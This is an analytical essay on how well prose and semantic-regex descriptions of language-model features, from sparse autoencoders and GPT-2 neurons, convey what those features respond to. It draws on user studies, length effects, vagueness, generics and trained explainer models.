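Two descriptions that both meet the 75% minimum may not be equally accurate, since one could have a detection score of 76% and the other 95%. Detection can also miss a difference like the one between "covering" and "reporting", because its negatives are random. The researchers' own check of the 12 features makes large errors unlikely, but they don't report how the two descriptions of each feature compared.

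In automatic tests on randomly chosen features, prose descriptions from max-acts usually did better than semantic regexes. Boggust and colleagues also tested *token-act-pair*, a method based on OpenAI's that gives the explainer model a list of tokens and activations from the five strongest examples. The table shows average scores for GPT-2 and median lengths across GPT-2 and two autoencoders for another language model, Gemma-2-2B.

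| Measure | Max-acts prose | Token-act-pair prose | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Median length in characters | 139 | 55 | 41 |

*Clarity* measures whether texts that the evaluator model writes from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. For *responsiveness* and *purity*, the evaluator rates how well existing texts fit the description. Responsiveness measures whether texts with higher ratings tend to have higher activations, and purity measures how well the ratings separate activating texts from the rest. *Faithfulness* measures whether GPT-2's output fits the description better when the researchers strengthen the feature than when they switch it off.

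Max-acts had a higher average than semantic regexes in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered six measures on each of three sets of features. The exception was clarity for the larger Gemma autoencoder, where semantic regexes scored 0.47 and max-acts 0.45. The GPT-2 averages in Boggust and colleagues' online results viewer differ somewhat from those in the paper, but max-acts is also higher on all six measures there.

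Boggust and colleagues write in their abstract that semantic regexes "match the accuracy of natural language". Their evidence is a statistical test of whether semantic regexes are worse by less than a 5% margin. Semantic regexes passed in only five of the 18 comparisons: clarity for all three sets of features, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma autoencoder. They scored 0.12 to 0.19 lower on purity. They beat token-act-pair on many measures, so "competitive with prose" would be a fairer summary than "as accurate as prose".

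Perhaps the patterns scored too low because the evaluator model, GPT-4o-mini, misread them. It has seen enormous amounts of prose but learned this notation from a short explanation and a few examples, and Boggust and colleagues saw it make grammatical errors when writing and judging patterns. If misreading were the main problem, a stronger model should have helped. But when they repeated the tests on 520 GPT-2 features with GPT-4o as both explainer and evaluator, the patterns' detection score rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. This doesn't rule out misreading, because GPT-4o was also new to the notation.

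In the same comparison, short prose clearly gained from the stronger model, GPT-4o. The detection score of token-act-pair, the short-prose method, rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and its responsiveness rose from 0.83 to 0.90. It had been slightly behind semantic regexes on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness. With GPT-4o it was ahead on all three, though by only 0.01 on detection and fuzzing. Semantic regexes still led on clarity, 0.68 to 0.59. The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes almost no difference to how the methods compare, but that is true only of semantic regexes and max-acts.

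The automatic scores also suggest that the experiment used the task most favourable to the patterns. Participants had to write texts that activate a feature, which is close to what clarity measures, and the two formats scored almost equally on clarity. The patterns did worse when the evaluator model had to recognise existing texts that activate a feature, possibly because they fit the feature's strongest examples closely and miss some of its weaker activity. If people have the same difficulty, asking them to predict which texts activate a feature could have favoured the prose.

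The semantic regexes in the experiment were much shorter than the max-acts descriptions. Half of the regexes were between 19 and 59 characters long, and half of the max-acts descriptions were between 119 and 166. For example, the semantic regex for a feature for the string "54" is `[:symbol 54:]`. The prose version is more than 100 characters long and describes the number as indicating a year, a time or some other quantity often associated with events. A reader could take that as a reason to exclude a house number, just as the participant excluded a sentence with no anticipation in it.

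Boggust and colleagues also gave the explainer model different random samples of the same feature's activating text and measured how often it produced identical descriptions. The rates were 33.6% for semantic regexes, 12.2% for token-act-pair and 0% for max-acts. This test counts two descriptions as different if a single word differs, which puts long prose at a disadvantage even when every reader would understand both versions the same way.

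A small change of wording sometimes matters, though. Two features in different layers of Gemma both activate on "Advertisement". One had the prose description "the word Advertisement", and the other had "advertisement markers", which could also include "Sponsored". Both had the semantic regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, so a reader could see at once that the features were alike.

### Did the notation make the difference?

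Suppose the format made no difference, so that each feature was equally likely to favour prose or the pattern. The probability that at least 9 of 12 features would favour the pattern is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.07,

where the terms in brackets are the numbers of ways to choose 9, 10, 11 and 12 features out of 12. This is suggestive at best, and it's a little too generous to the patterns, because the nine features include any on which the two formats tied. If each feature had a 10% chance of a tie and was otherwise equally likely to go either way, the probability would be 0.13.

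With about six readers per feature and format, one person can also decide which format wins. If five people score 9 and the sixth scores 0, the average falls from 9 to 7.5. A single misreading like the one about "p.m." could therefore make prose lose a feature, even if the other five readers understood the description perfectly. Each participant contributed to six features, so the 12 results aren't fully independent. Counting wins also leaves out the size of the differences, and prose won two of its three features by a wide margin.

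Even a much larger study of this design could not show that the notation itself helps people, because the descriptions differed in length as well as notation. Typical semantic regexes were less than a third as long as typical max-acts descriptions. The mistake about "expected to" came from an unnecessary clause, which a short phrase such as "forms of 'expect' followed by 'to'" would have left out without using brackets. For the other feature, "a time followed by the characters 'p.m.'" would probably have worked as well as the pattern.

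The two kinds of description differed in more than length. To write prose, the explainer model received 20 snippets, with every token above 60% of the feature's maximum activation highlighted. To write patterns, it received ten snippets, with a highlighting cut-off of 30%, and instructions to use the simplest pattern with the fewest parts. So the two descriptions of a feature could differ in content because they were based on different evidence.

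A better experiment would include short, exact prose as a third format. If readers did as well with short prose as with semantic regexes, and worse with long prose, the notation would be unnecessary. Token-act-pair descriptions, which have a median length of 55 characters, would be a convenient starting point, especially if a stronger model wrote them. Having people or a model translate each semantic regex into plain English would be better still, because the two versions would then cover exactly the same texts.

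The age of the models also limits the result. GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards, and newer explainer models may write prose with fewer stray clauses than GPT-4o-mini. The notation may also suit the features of larger models less well. In the models Boggust and colleagues examined, descriptions of features in later layers relied more on fields and less on lexemes. If features in newer models are even more abstract, more of each pattern will consist of fields, where the notation is no more exact than prose. Only three of the experiment's 12 features came from the last four layers of GPT-2, and five came from the first four.

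Boggust and colleagues write that they kept the user study small to make it practical. They had already measured reliability on thousands of features, and they meant the study to give qualitative insight into how experts interpret descriptions. They suggest that larger studies could measure how much semantic regexes help.

This is a good defence of the individual cases. One participant is enough to show that a reader can mistake a stray detail for a condition, and the participant's phrase makes it fairly clear what went wrong. But the researchers chose which cases to report, so the cases can't show how common such mistakes are. The defence also doesn't extend to the more general claim in Boggust and colleagues' abstract, that semantic regexes "help people build accurate mental models" of features. Supporting that claim about a format's effect on readers would take the kind of quantitative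 comparison the researchers say they weren't trying to make.

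## What do extra words do to a reader?

Length may explain some of the apparent effect of notation in Boggust and colleagues' experiment. Extra words can change what a reader takes a description to mean. They also take time to read and can make the reader more confident without making them more accurate. Most of the evidence on time and confidence comes from studies of explanations of a model's decisions or answers, not of feature descriptions.

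### How a stray detail becomes a condition

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that we understand other people partly by assuming that they are trying to be helpful. Two of his maxims for helpful speakers are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), and to be relevant (relation). Because listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, they infer things that the speaker didn't say. If a receptionist says "the lift on the left is working", most people will conclude that the one on the right is not.

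Suppose that a feature fires on the word "receipt" wherever it appears. One description of it is "the word 'receipt'". Another is "the word 'receipt', often when someone is returning goods to a shop". (The feature and both descriptions are invented.) Someone who reads the longer description might reason as follows:

1. The description mentions returning goods.
2. The writer would have mentioned this only if it mattered.
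3. If the feature fired on every "receipt", the first three words would have been enough.
4. So the feature probably fires on "receipt" only when the text is about returning goods.

This reader expects the feature to fire on "She kept the receipt in case the coat didn't fit", but not on "The waiter brought the receipt" or "He acknowledged receipt of the letter". The feature fires on all three, so the reader's recall on these texts is 1/3. Someone who had read only the description "the word 'receipt'" would have predicted all three.

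The mistake is in the reading, because "often" allows exceptions and a careful reader would include all three texts. If the explainer model had left out "often", the same answers would have been a correct reading of an inaccurate description.

The reasoning is less sensible for an explainer model's description than for one from a colleague who had tested the feature on many kinds of text. The model bases its description on what a few dozen snippets have in common. If most of them happen to be about returning goods, the description may mention returns whether or not they affect the feature.

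Bayes's rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the reader starts out thinking that "every receipt" and "only receipts for returns" are equally likely. A careful colleague might mention returns 90% of the time if they were a condition and 10% of the time if they were not. After hearing the detail, the reader should believe that it is a condition with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

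An explainer model might also mention returns 90% of the time if they were a condition, but 60% of the time if they were merely common in its snippets. The probability is then only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

A reader who trusts the model's choice of details as they would the colleague's will therefore be too quick to exclude texts. Some details are real conditions, and removing those would make readers over-generalise, but readers can't tell which ones from the wording alone.

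The expert who took anticipation to be a condition for "expected to" seems to have reasoned this way, but that is only one case. A direct test would give two groups the same description, but tell one that a researcher wrote it after testing the feature and the other that a language model wrote it from 20 snippets. If Grice's account is right, the first group should predict that the feature activates on a narrower range of text.

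### How much work is a longer explanation?

To measure the effort of reading separately from changes in meaning, researchers need explanations in which every word affects the meaning and every term has a fixed definition. Logical rules come close to this. Two sets of experiments, run by mostly the same researchers, used such rules: *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

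Participants read that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and now recommended food or medicine to them. The explanation was a *decision set*, a collection of separate if-then rules, which the researchers wrote by hand. One rule might be that on a rainy weekend the alien wants vegetables or spices. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods counted as vegetables. The researchers used aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

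Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants had to say whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367. They added two tasks, in which participants predicted the recommendation and said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added, counting only correct answers.

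| Change to the rules | Narayanan, food | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, food | Lage, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining new concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

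In the length experiments, explanations ranged from two to ten lines. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that the eight extra lines slowed participants by 26 to 30 seconds. Lage and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown of eight to nine seconds. In the text, they describe it as significant only for food, although the p-value in their table is smaller for medicine.

Participants spent more time on new concepts than on new lines. In one example, the rules defined "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and used the word in a later rule. Both teams expected such definitions to help, but participants were faster when the later rule spelled out "coughing or checking the news". Part of the delay may come from the extra line that a definition needs. Still, the number of characters is clearly a poor measure of a reader's effort. "Reflexive pronouns" is shorter than a list of the words themselves,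 but it probably saves time only for readers who already know the term.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Narayanan and colleagues report regression weights of −0.012 per extra line for food and −0.017 for medicine. They call these logistic regression weights, which would make the loss of accuracy tiny. But logistic weights that small could not have reached the reported p-values (0.004 and 0.0001) with only about 1,000 answers in each experiment, so they are more likely to be changes in the share of correct answers. If so, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points, which doesn't fit the researchers' summary that the variations had "little effect on accuracy". Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length on accuracy, and their estimates were slightly positive.

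Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions. The remaining participants could make up for a longer explanation by taking more time. Someone browsing hundreds of features has less reason to read each description to the end, so length might reduce their accuracy more. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of a house-price model in which longer explanations made it harder for people to predict the model's output accurately.

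In Lage and colleagues' length experiment, the kind of question affected accuracy more than length did. Some questions asked whether a small change to the input would change the answer, which is similar to asking about a near miss. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer over these questions than over simple predictions, and they made more mistakes. The estimated effects imply that someone who got 90% of the simple predictions right would get about 62% of these questions right for food and 69% for medicine. Some of the difference must come from having to work out two cases instead of one. Even so, people who can apply a rule to a given case evidently can't always say which changes matter.

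All these results are about logical rules. Unlike prose, a rule has no words like "often", so readers don't have to decide whether a detail is a condition. The rules also determined the correct answers, so every mistake was a reading error. The experiments can't show whether longer descriptions make people better or worse at predicting a real feature.

Extra words in a one-sentence description probably add little work for the reader. Max-acts descriptions were typically only a line or two longer than semantic regexes. Even if an extra line of prose took as long to read as the slowest extra line of rules, 3.8 seconds, reading 1,000 descriptions that were each one line longer would take about an hour more. The added time is a good reason to keep labels short in a long list, but it is unlikely to explain why someone misunderstands a particular feature.

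How the conditions depend on one another may matter more than how many there are. Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people described local decision boundaries faster and more accurately from decision sets than from *rule lists*, where each rule begins with "otherwise". Consider this invented list:

1. If the text mentions a refund, the feature does not fire.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "receipt", the feature fires.
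3. Otherwise, if it contains "invoice", the feature fires.

The third rule applies only to texts that contain "invoice", do not contain "receipt" and do not mention a refund. In general, rule n applies only if its own condition holds and all n − 1 earlier conditions fail. With separate rules, a reader can look for the one that applies, although the rules can conflict if more than one does. This study also tested rules, but even a short prose description with several uses of "unless" and "except" would make a similar demand on the reader.

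### Confidence without accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a language model's answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, or short trivia. The researchers chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

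In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had written at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

On the multiple-choice questions, the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, and the researchers' instructions set the explanation's length. A longer explanation was therefore no sign of a better answer. It could still have helped readers judge the answer by giving them more to check, but then it should have raised their confidence in right answers and lowered it in wrong ones.

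A reader's confidence in a model's answers can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely it matches the actual rate of correct answers, and *discrimination* is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a reader gives its right answers an average probability of 0.75 of being correct and its wrong answers 0.65. The reader's confidence averages 0.70, which is 20 points too high. If longer explanations add 0.10 to every estimate, the overconfidence grows to 30 points, while the gap between right and wrong answers stays the same.

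Some wording did help, by giving readers information about whether the answer was likely to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the expressed uncertainty to the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved.

Readers of feature descriptions predict activations instead of judging answers, but misplaced confidence could still harm them, even if their predictions stay the same. Suppose checking a prediction against the model takes one minute, and an unnoticed mistake wastes four minutes later. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%. A reader who is right 60% of the time but thinks it is 70% will check every prediction. If a longer description raises that estimate to 80% without improving accuracy, the reader will stop checking and lose an average of 1.6 minutes per prediction (0.4 × 4) instead of one.

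Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study of systems that help doctors make decisions, which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the systems too much. When explanations were short or missing, people didn't over-rely on the systems, but they trusted them less.

Language models that score descriptions might also favour longer ones. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) show an evaluator model a text that strongly activated a neuron and ask which of two descriptions explains it more accurately. They tell the model not to prefer a description "just because it is longer or more detailed". The precaution is sensible, but it isn't evidence that evaluator models have this bias or that an instruction removes it.

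The same instructions help longer descriptions in another way. A description should win if any one of its themes explains the text, and the evaluator model should not penalise it for the others. Suppose that each theme has an independent 5% chance of fitting a text by accident. A description with k themes then has a probability of

1 − 0.95^k

of fitting at least once, which is 10% for two themes and 34% for eight. In one of the paper's examples, a description that covered sleep, restarting, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays beat a description mainly about sleep. The text was a piece of computer code.

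The longer description may well have been better, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But the evaluator model could not identify which of the extra themes were wrong, as in any test that uses only activating texts. The researchers validated the model as a substitute for human annotators, but the annotators followed the same protocol, so their agreement with the model doesn't address this problem.

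### Why shorter isn't always easier

Everyday conversations with chatbots don't support a simple rule that longer text is harder to understand. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that people in the United States had with ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. It looked for signs of difficulty in users repeating or rephrasing a request, or asking for clarification because an answer had confused them.

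In both subjects, each extra word in the average answer was associated with 0.3% lower odds of a repeated request, which compounds to about 26% lower odds for 100 extra words (1 − 0.997^100). If length by itself made answers harder, both signs of difficulty should have become more common as answers grew longer.

For clarification requests about money, longer answers went with fewer requests when the text contained few nouns, verbs and adjectives relative to other words, and with more requests when it was dense with them. The two predicted curves crossed at around 150 to 200 words, which is far longer than a typical feature description, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating that range as a general threshold.

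Nobody assigned these answers at random, so the results don't show that adding words prevents confusion. A longer answer may have answered a follow-up question in advance, or people who asked clearer questions may have received longer answers. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants read a language model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, participants detected the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones.

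Repeated requests and clarifications also leave out mistakes that people don't notice. If a reader wrongly feels sure that the feature won't fire on "The waiter brought the receipt", they have no reason to ask about it. If longer text makes people more confident, they could ask fewer questions without understanding any better.

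## What do phrases such as "related to" leave undecided?

Two people can understand every word in a description and still disagree about where the feature stops firing, because the wording doesn't specify this. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. They see vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context as drawbacks of natural language itself. Each leaves something different undecided and needs a different remedy.

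### Vague, ambiguous and context-dependent descriptions

A description is *vague* if it has no clear boundary between what it covers and what it doesn't. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) studies a feature of Llama 3.1 8B described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". Espresso clearly counts and a bicycle clearly doesn't, but it's unclear whether a mug or a café does.

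A description is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". This could mean words that begin with those two letters, such as "angle", or words with a negative prefix, such as "unhappy" and "nonsense". It is fairly clear which words fit each meaning, but the two meanings cover almost entirely different words.

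A description is *context-dependent* if its meaning changes with the situation. Another neuron had the description "mentions of pizza and related food items". To people choosing from a menu, the related items are probably pasta and salad, while to people writing a shopping list they are flour and cheese. The meaning of "between" also depends on context. A shop that is open between Monday and Friday is open on both days, but the towns between Paris and Lyon don't include Paris or Lyon. Someone who read Huang and colleagues' "years between 2000 and 2003" as excluding the end years would expect the neuron to fire on two years instead of four.

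One or two extra words can often remove an ambiguity ("words that begin with 'an'") or supply missing context ("pizza and its ingredients"). Vagueness is harder to remove, because extra words may only change which cases are borderline. "Coffee drinks" excludes the mug and the café, but a reader could still wonder whether it includes coffee liqueur.

Removing an ambiguity can also make a description worse. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fired on "exposure" in those contexts, but also in a sentence about a photographer's camera settings, which no reasonable reading of the description covers. "The word 'exposure'" would have been a better description, because the word has several senses and the feature fired on every one the researchers tried.

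### "Specifically", "particularly" and "mostly"

Huang and colleagues discuss three descriptions with a common structure:

- "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods"
- "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai"
- "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s"

Each description gives a general concept and then a narrower one. The wording leaves unclear whether the neuron also fires on the rest of the general concept, such as question marks, places far from Shanghai, or the year 1995.

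The description about punctuation has at least three reasonable readings. "Specifically periods" could narrow the general concept, so that only periods at the ends of sentences count. It could instead give the most typical case, so that question marks and exclamation marks count too. Or "sentence-ending" could just describe what periods usually do, so that every period counts, including the one in "Dr.". The table shows which of six invented texts should make the neuron fire under each reading.

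| Text | Only sentence-ending periods | Any sentence-ending mark | Any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed. | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the shop closed? | no | yes | no |
| Close the door! | no | yes | no |
| a letter from Dr. Jones | no | no | yes |
| a price of 3.50 | no | no | yes |
| red, green and blue | no | no | no |

All three readings agree on only two of the six texts. Suppose the neuron fires on any sentence-ending mark. A reader who expects it to fire only on sentence-ending periods has a precision of 1 on these texts but a recall of 1/3. If the neuron fires only on sentence-ending periods and the reader expects it to fire on any sentence-ending mark, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. Most sentences in ordinary prose end with a period, so random samples of it would rarely reveal the difference between these two readings.

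"Mostly" is also vague. A reader of "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" should expect some other years to make the neuron fire but can't tell which. "2000s" can mean either a decade or a century.

This wording may be reasonable when an explainer model has limited evidence. If all its snippets contain periods, they don't show whether the feature also responds to question marks. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers both the observed pattern and a possible broader one, but readers can't tell whether it means that question marks count or that they weren't tested. "Periods at the ends of sentences; other marks not tested" would be only slightly longer and would make this clear.

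### Is the explainer model wrong, or the reader?

When a description has several reasonable readings, we can still attribute some mistakes to the description or the reader by sorting texts into those that every reading covers, those that no reading covers, and those on which the readings differ. Every reading covers "The shop is closed.", so if the feature doesn't fire on it, the description is wrong. If the feature fires but the reader didn't expect it to, the reader has misread the description. The readings differ on "Is the shop closed?", so a wrong prediction there comes from the ambiguous wording rather than from a clear misreading or a clear error in the description. The explainer model is at fault only if its evidence would have supported a clearer description.

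Because Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences, the low precision and recall in their audit (F1 averaged 0.56) mainly reflect errors in the descriptions. Some of these errors occurred in descriptions that used "specifically" to narrow a general concept. One description was "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots". The neuron fired on "Raspberry Pi", the name of a small computer, but not on "Ubuntu", a version of Linux. Another was about proper names, specifically those of mathematicians, scientists and artists, and the neuron fired on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". Ubuntu and Hawking fit both the general concept and the narrower one, so clarifying which was meant would not have fixed these errors. A person using the descriptions would face both such errors and the ambiguous cases that the researchers left out.

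Puri and colleagues provide some evidence of how common undecided cases are. They had language models rate texts as not expressing, partially expressing, or clearly expressing the concept in a description. GPT-4o chose "partially" 24,766 times and "clearly" 19,716 times. GPT-4o mini's ratings matched 93% of GPT-4o's "not expressing" ratings and 79% of its "clearly" ratings, but only 45% of its "partially" ratings.

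Language models produced these ratings, and some of the disagreement must be due to differences in the models' abilities. But people would probably also disagree most about partial cases, which are closest to the edge of the description. Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases before calculating responsiveness and purity. This makes the measures more reliable, but a description can then score highly while leaving many texts undecided.

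### Have newer explainer models fixed the problem?

The audit by Huang and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of accuracy, since it tested single neurons of an old model. But sparse autoencoder features create a new difficulty, because many respond to something narrower than an explainer model's first description.

Among 1,000 features from one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, Puri and colleagues found a group whose descriptions had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. These descriptions were close enough to the right concept for an evaluator model to recognise texts that activated the feature, but too imprecise for it to write new ones. The earlier description "belt" has this problem.

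Neuronpedia's descriptions were less clear for larger autoencoders, with average clarity of 0.43 at about 16,000 features and 0.29 at about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. If so, a description such as "related to web development" could become less useful as autoencoders improve, even though the explainer model is no worse.

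*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer model to avoid descriptions that sound plausible but don't lead to texts that activate the feature. The explainer receives a feature's direction and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each feature, and another language model writes texts based on each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like the best candidate and less likely to write ones like a lower-scoring candidate.

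The table shows how the descriptions of two features changed over two rounds of this training. The success rate is how often a text written from the description activated the feature.

| Stage | Ship feature | Success | HTML feature | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Naval ships and their specifications | 0% | HTML tags and their attributes | 0% |
| First round | Shipbuilding and naval history, particularly ship classes and their fates | 80% | HTML tags, specifically the opening tag for a table footnote | 0% |
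| Second round | Shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly of Royal Navy ships | 100% | HTML tags for superscript | 100% |

A more specific description isn't necessarily better. The second description of the HTML feature is narrower than the first but names the wrong tag, so it was no more useful for writing texts that activate the feature.

A description can cover what a feature responds to and still have a success rate of zero. Neuronpedia described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text about an HTML button written from this description had an activation of 0. The trained explainer model linked the feature to the programming language Dart. Dart code is still code, so Neuronpedia's description covers it. But suppose that only 2% of the texts a reader might write from that description would mention Dart. The chance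 that ten such texts all miss it is 0.98^10, or 82%. A writer who chooses a typical example has made no mistake, so the failure comes from the description's low precision.

Across six tests, on two layers of each of three models, the average success rate was 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 27% to 58% for those written by the trained explainer model. In four of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved most of this improvement without special training. Better explainer models therefore write more useful descriptions, but a large share of the texts based on these descriptions still fail to activate the feature.

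The training also doesn't require the explainer model to settle the cases that worried Huang and colleagues. A candidate description can get a high score from a single strongly activating text even if its wording leaves unclear what else counts. The final description of the ship feature has a perfect success rate but still uses "particularly", so a reader can't tell whether the commissioning of an American ship should activate the feature.

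Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained an explainer model on features' directions, but tried to avoid broad descriptions by filtering the training examples. They had a language model rate Neuronpedia's descriptions for specificity and for how well the activating texts supported them, and kept only those that met a minimum standard. With the largest model and the most training data, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of the features whose Neuronpedia descriptions met this standard and 56% of those whose descriptions met a stricter one.

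Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these references doesn't establish that a description is correct. Agreement is especially weak evidence about how broad a description should be. If the reference contains "related to", a language model comparing the two could rate either a narrow or a broad description as agreeing with it.

### What does "this feature responds to colours" imply?

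A description can leave undecided which cases it covers even without a word like "related". "This feature responds to colours" is a *generic statement*, a generalisation about a kind of thing that doesn't specify how many members of the kind it applies to. Such statements can be true even when many members don't fit. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) gives the examples "Robins lay eggs", which sounds true although only the females do, and "Mosquitos carry malaria", which sounds true although very few do.

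Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested generics about invented animals, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some participants learned what percentage of the animals had a property and judged whether the generic was true. Others read the generic and estimated the percentage. People accepted generics even when only 10% of the animals had the property, but those who read the same statements estimated that nearly all of the animals had it. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, suggest that this asymmetry might help explain how unwarranted generalisations, such as stereotypes, spread.

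This evidence is about animals, but feature descriptions can lead readers to the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' neuron for "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The description may well be true as an ordinary English generic, and a reader who concludes that the neuron fires on nearly all colour words is also interpreting it in the ordinary way. The reader over-generalises, even though neither the reader nor the explainer model has misused the language.

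Huang and colleagues read each description as a claim about all and only the inputs it covers. That may be too strict as an account of what the English means, but if readers take generics to apply to nearly all cases, they will use a similar reading when they predict the neuron's behaviour.

Tessler and Goodman's model explains how the asymmetry could arise. Let p be the share of colour words on which the feature fires. The generic is true if p is above some threshold θ, but the listener doesn't know θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that a share of p is high enough is then p itself, so after hearing the generic, the listener's belief in each possible share is

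P(p | generic) ∝ P(p) × p,

where P(p) is how likely the listener thought that share was beforehand. Hearing the generic therefore shifts belief towards higher shares.

Suppose a reader thinks that 98% of features fire on no colour words, 1% fire on a tenth of them, and 1% fire on nine-tenths. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of colour words (p) | Belief before | Belief before × p | Belief after |
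|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

After reading "this feature responds to colours", the reader is 90% sure that the feature fires on most colour words.

Suppose that the feature fires on only a tenth of colour words, and that the explainer model can write either the generic or nothing. The reader would give the true share a probability of 0.1 after reading the generic, but only 0.01 after reading nothing. In the simplest version of Tessler and Goodman's model, the probability of choosing the generic is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. The generic is worth writing because it rules out the 98% of features that have nothing to do with colours, but it makes the reader think the feature is much broader than it is.

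Experience could correct this. A reader who has learned that features firing on a tenth of colour words are nine times as common as features firing on nine-tenths would consider the two kinds equally likely after reading the same description. Tessler and Goodman's model closely matched people's judgements of whether generics are true, including statements about animals and about people's habits. Nobody seems to have tested the model on feature descriptions, where readers may have little idea of how broad features usually are.

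Explainer models could also avoid generics by describing their evidence in the past tense, as in "fired on 'violet', 'pink' and two other colour words". In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants judged generic conclusions more generalisable than past-tense ones but rated the past-tense ones more credible. An earlier study of laypeople found no difference in generalisability, so the effect may depend on the readers. Adding "usually" or "typically" might help less, because people may also accept those words on little evidence and infer too much from them.

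### Can a vague description be honest?

Exact wording would sometimes be misleading, because some features have no sharp boundary. A feature's response may weaken gradually as text gets further from its main topic. If so, "mentions of coffee and related terms" might be more accurate than a list of drinks that seems complete.

Ronge and colleagues' results partly support this defence. They wrote sentences in four categories of relatedness to coffee, from completely unrelated to clearly about it, and the feature's average and maximum activations increased from each category to the next. The categories also show how uncertain "related" is, because the "loosely related" one includes a sentence about a macchiato, a coffee drink.

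Even when a feature's activation decreases gradually, vague wording is only justified if the activation decreases in roughly the way a reader would expect. In a passage about a café, the coffee feature was inactive on "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". A ristretto is a kind of espresso, so most readers who know the word would expect the feature to fire on it. A description can also be precise about a gradual decrease, for example "strongest on 'coffee', weaker on words for related things, inactive on 'ristretto' and 'crema'". That would be more useful than "related terms" to someone who has to decide whether the feature will fire on a particular text.

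A vague description can also hide the fact that a feature responds to something specific. Ronge and colleagues found a feature described as "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". It fired on the letters "mor", including in words that have nothing to do with the country. A reader would take "related concepts" to mean topics such as North Africa, but the feature depends on spelling. Because the researchers chose their examples to illustrate problems and tested them on small samples of text, they can't say how often this happens.

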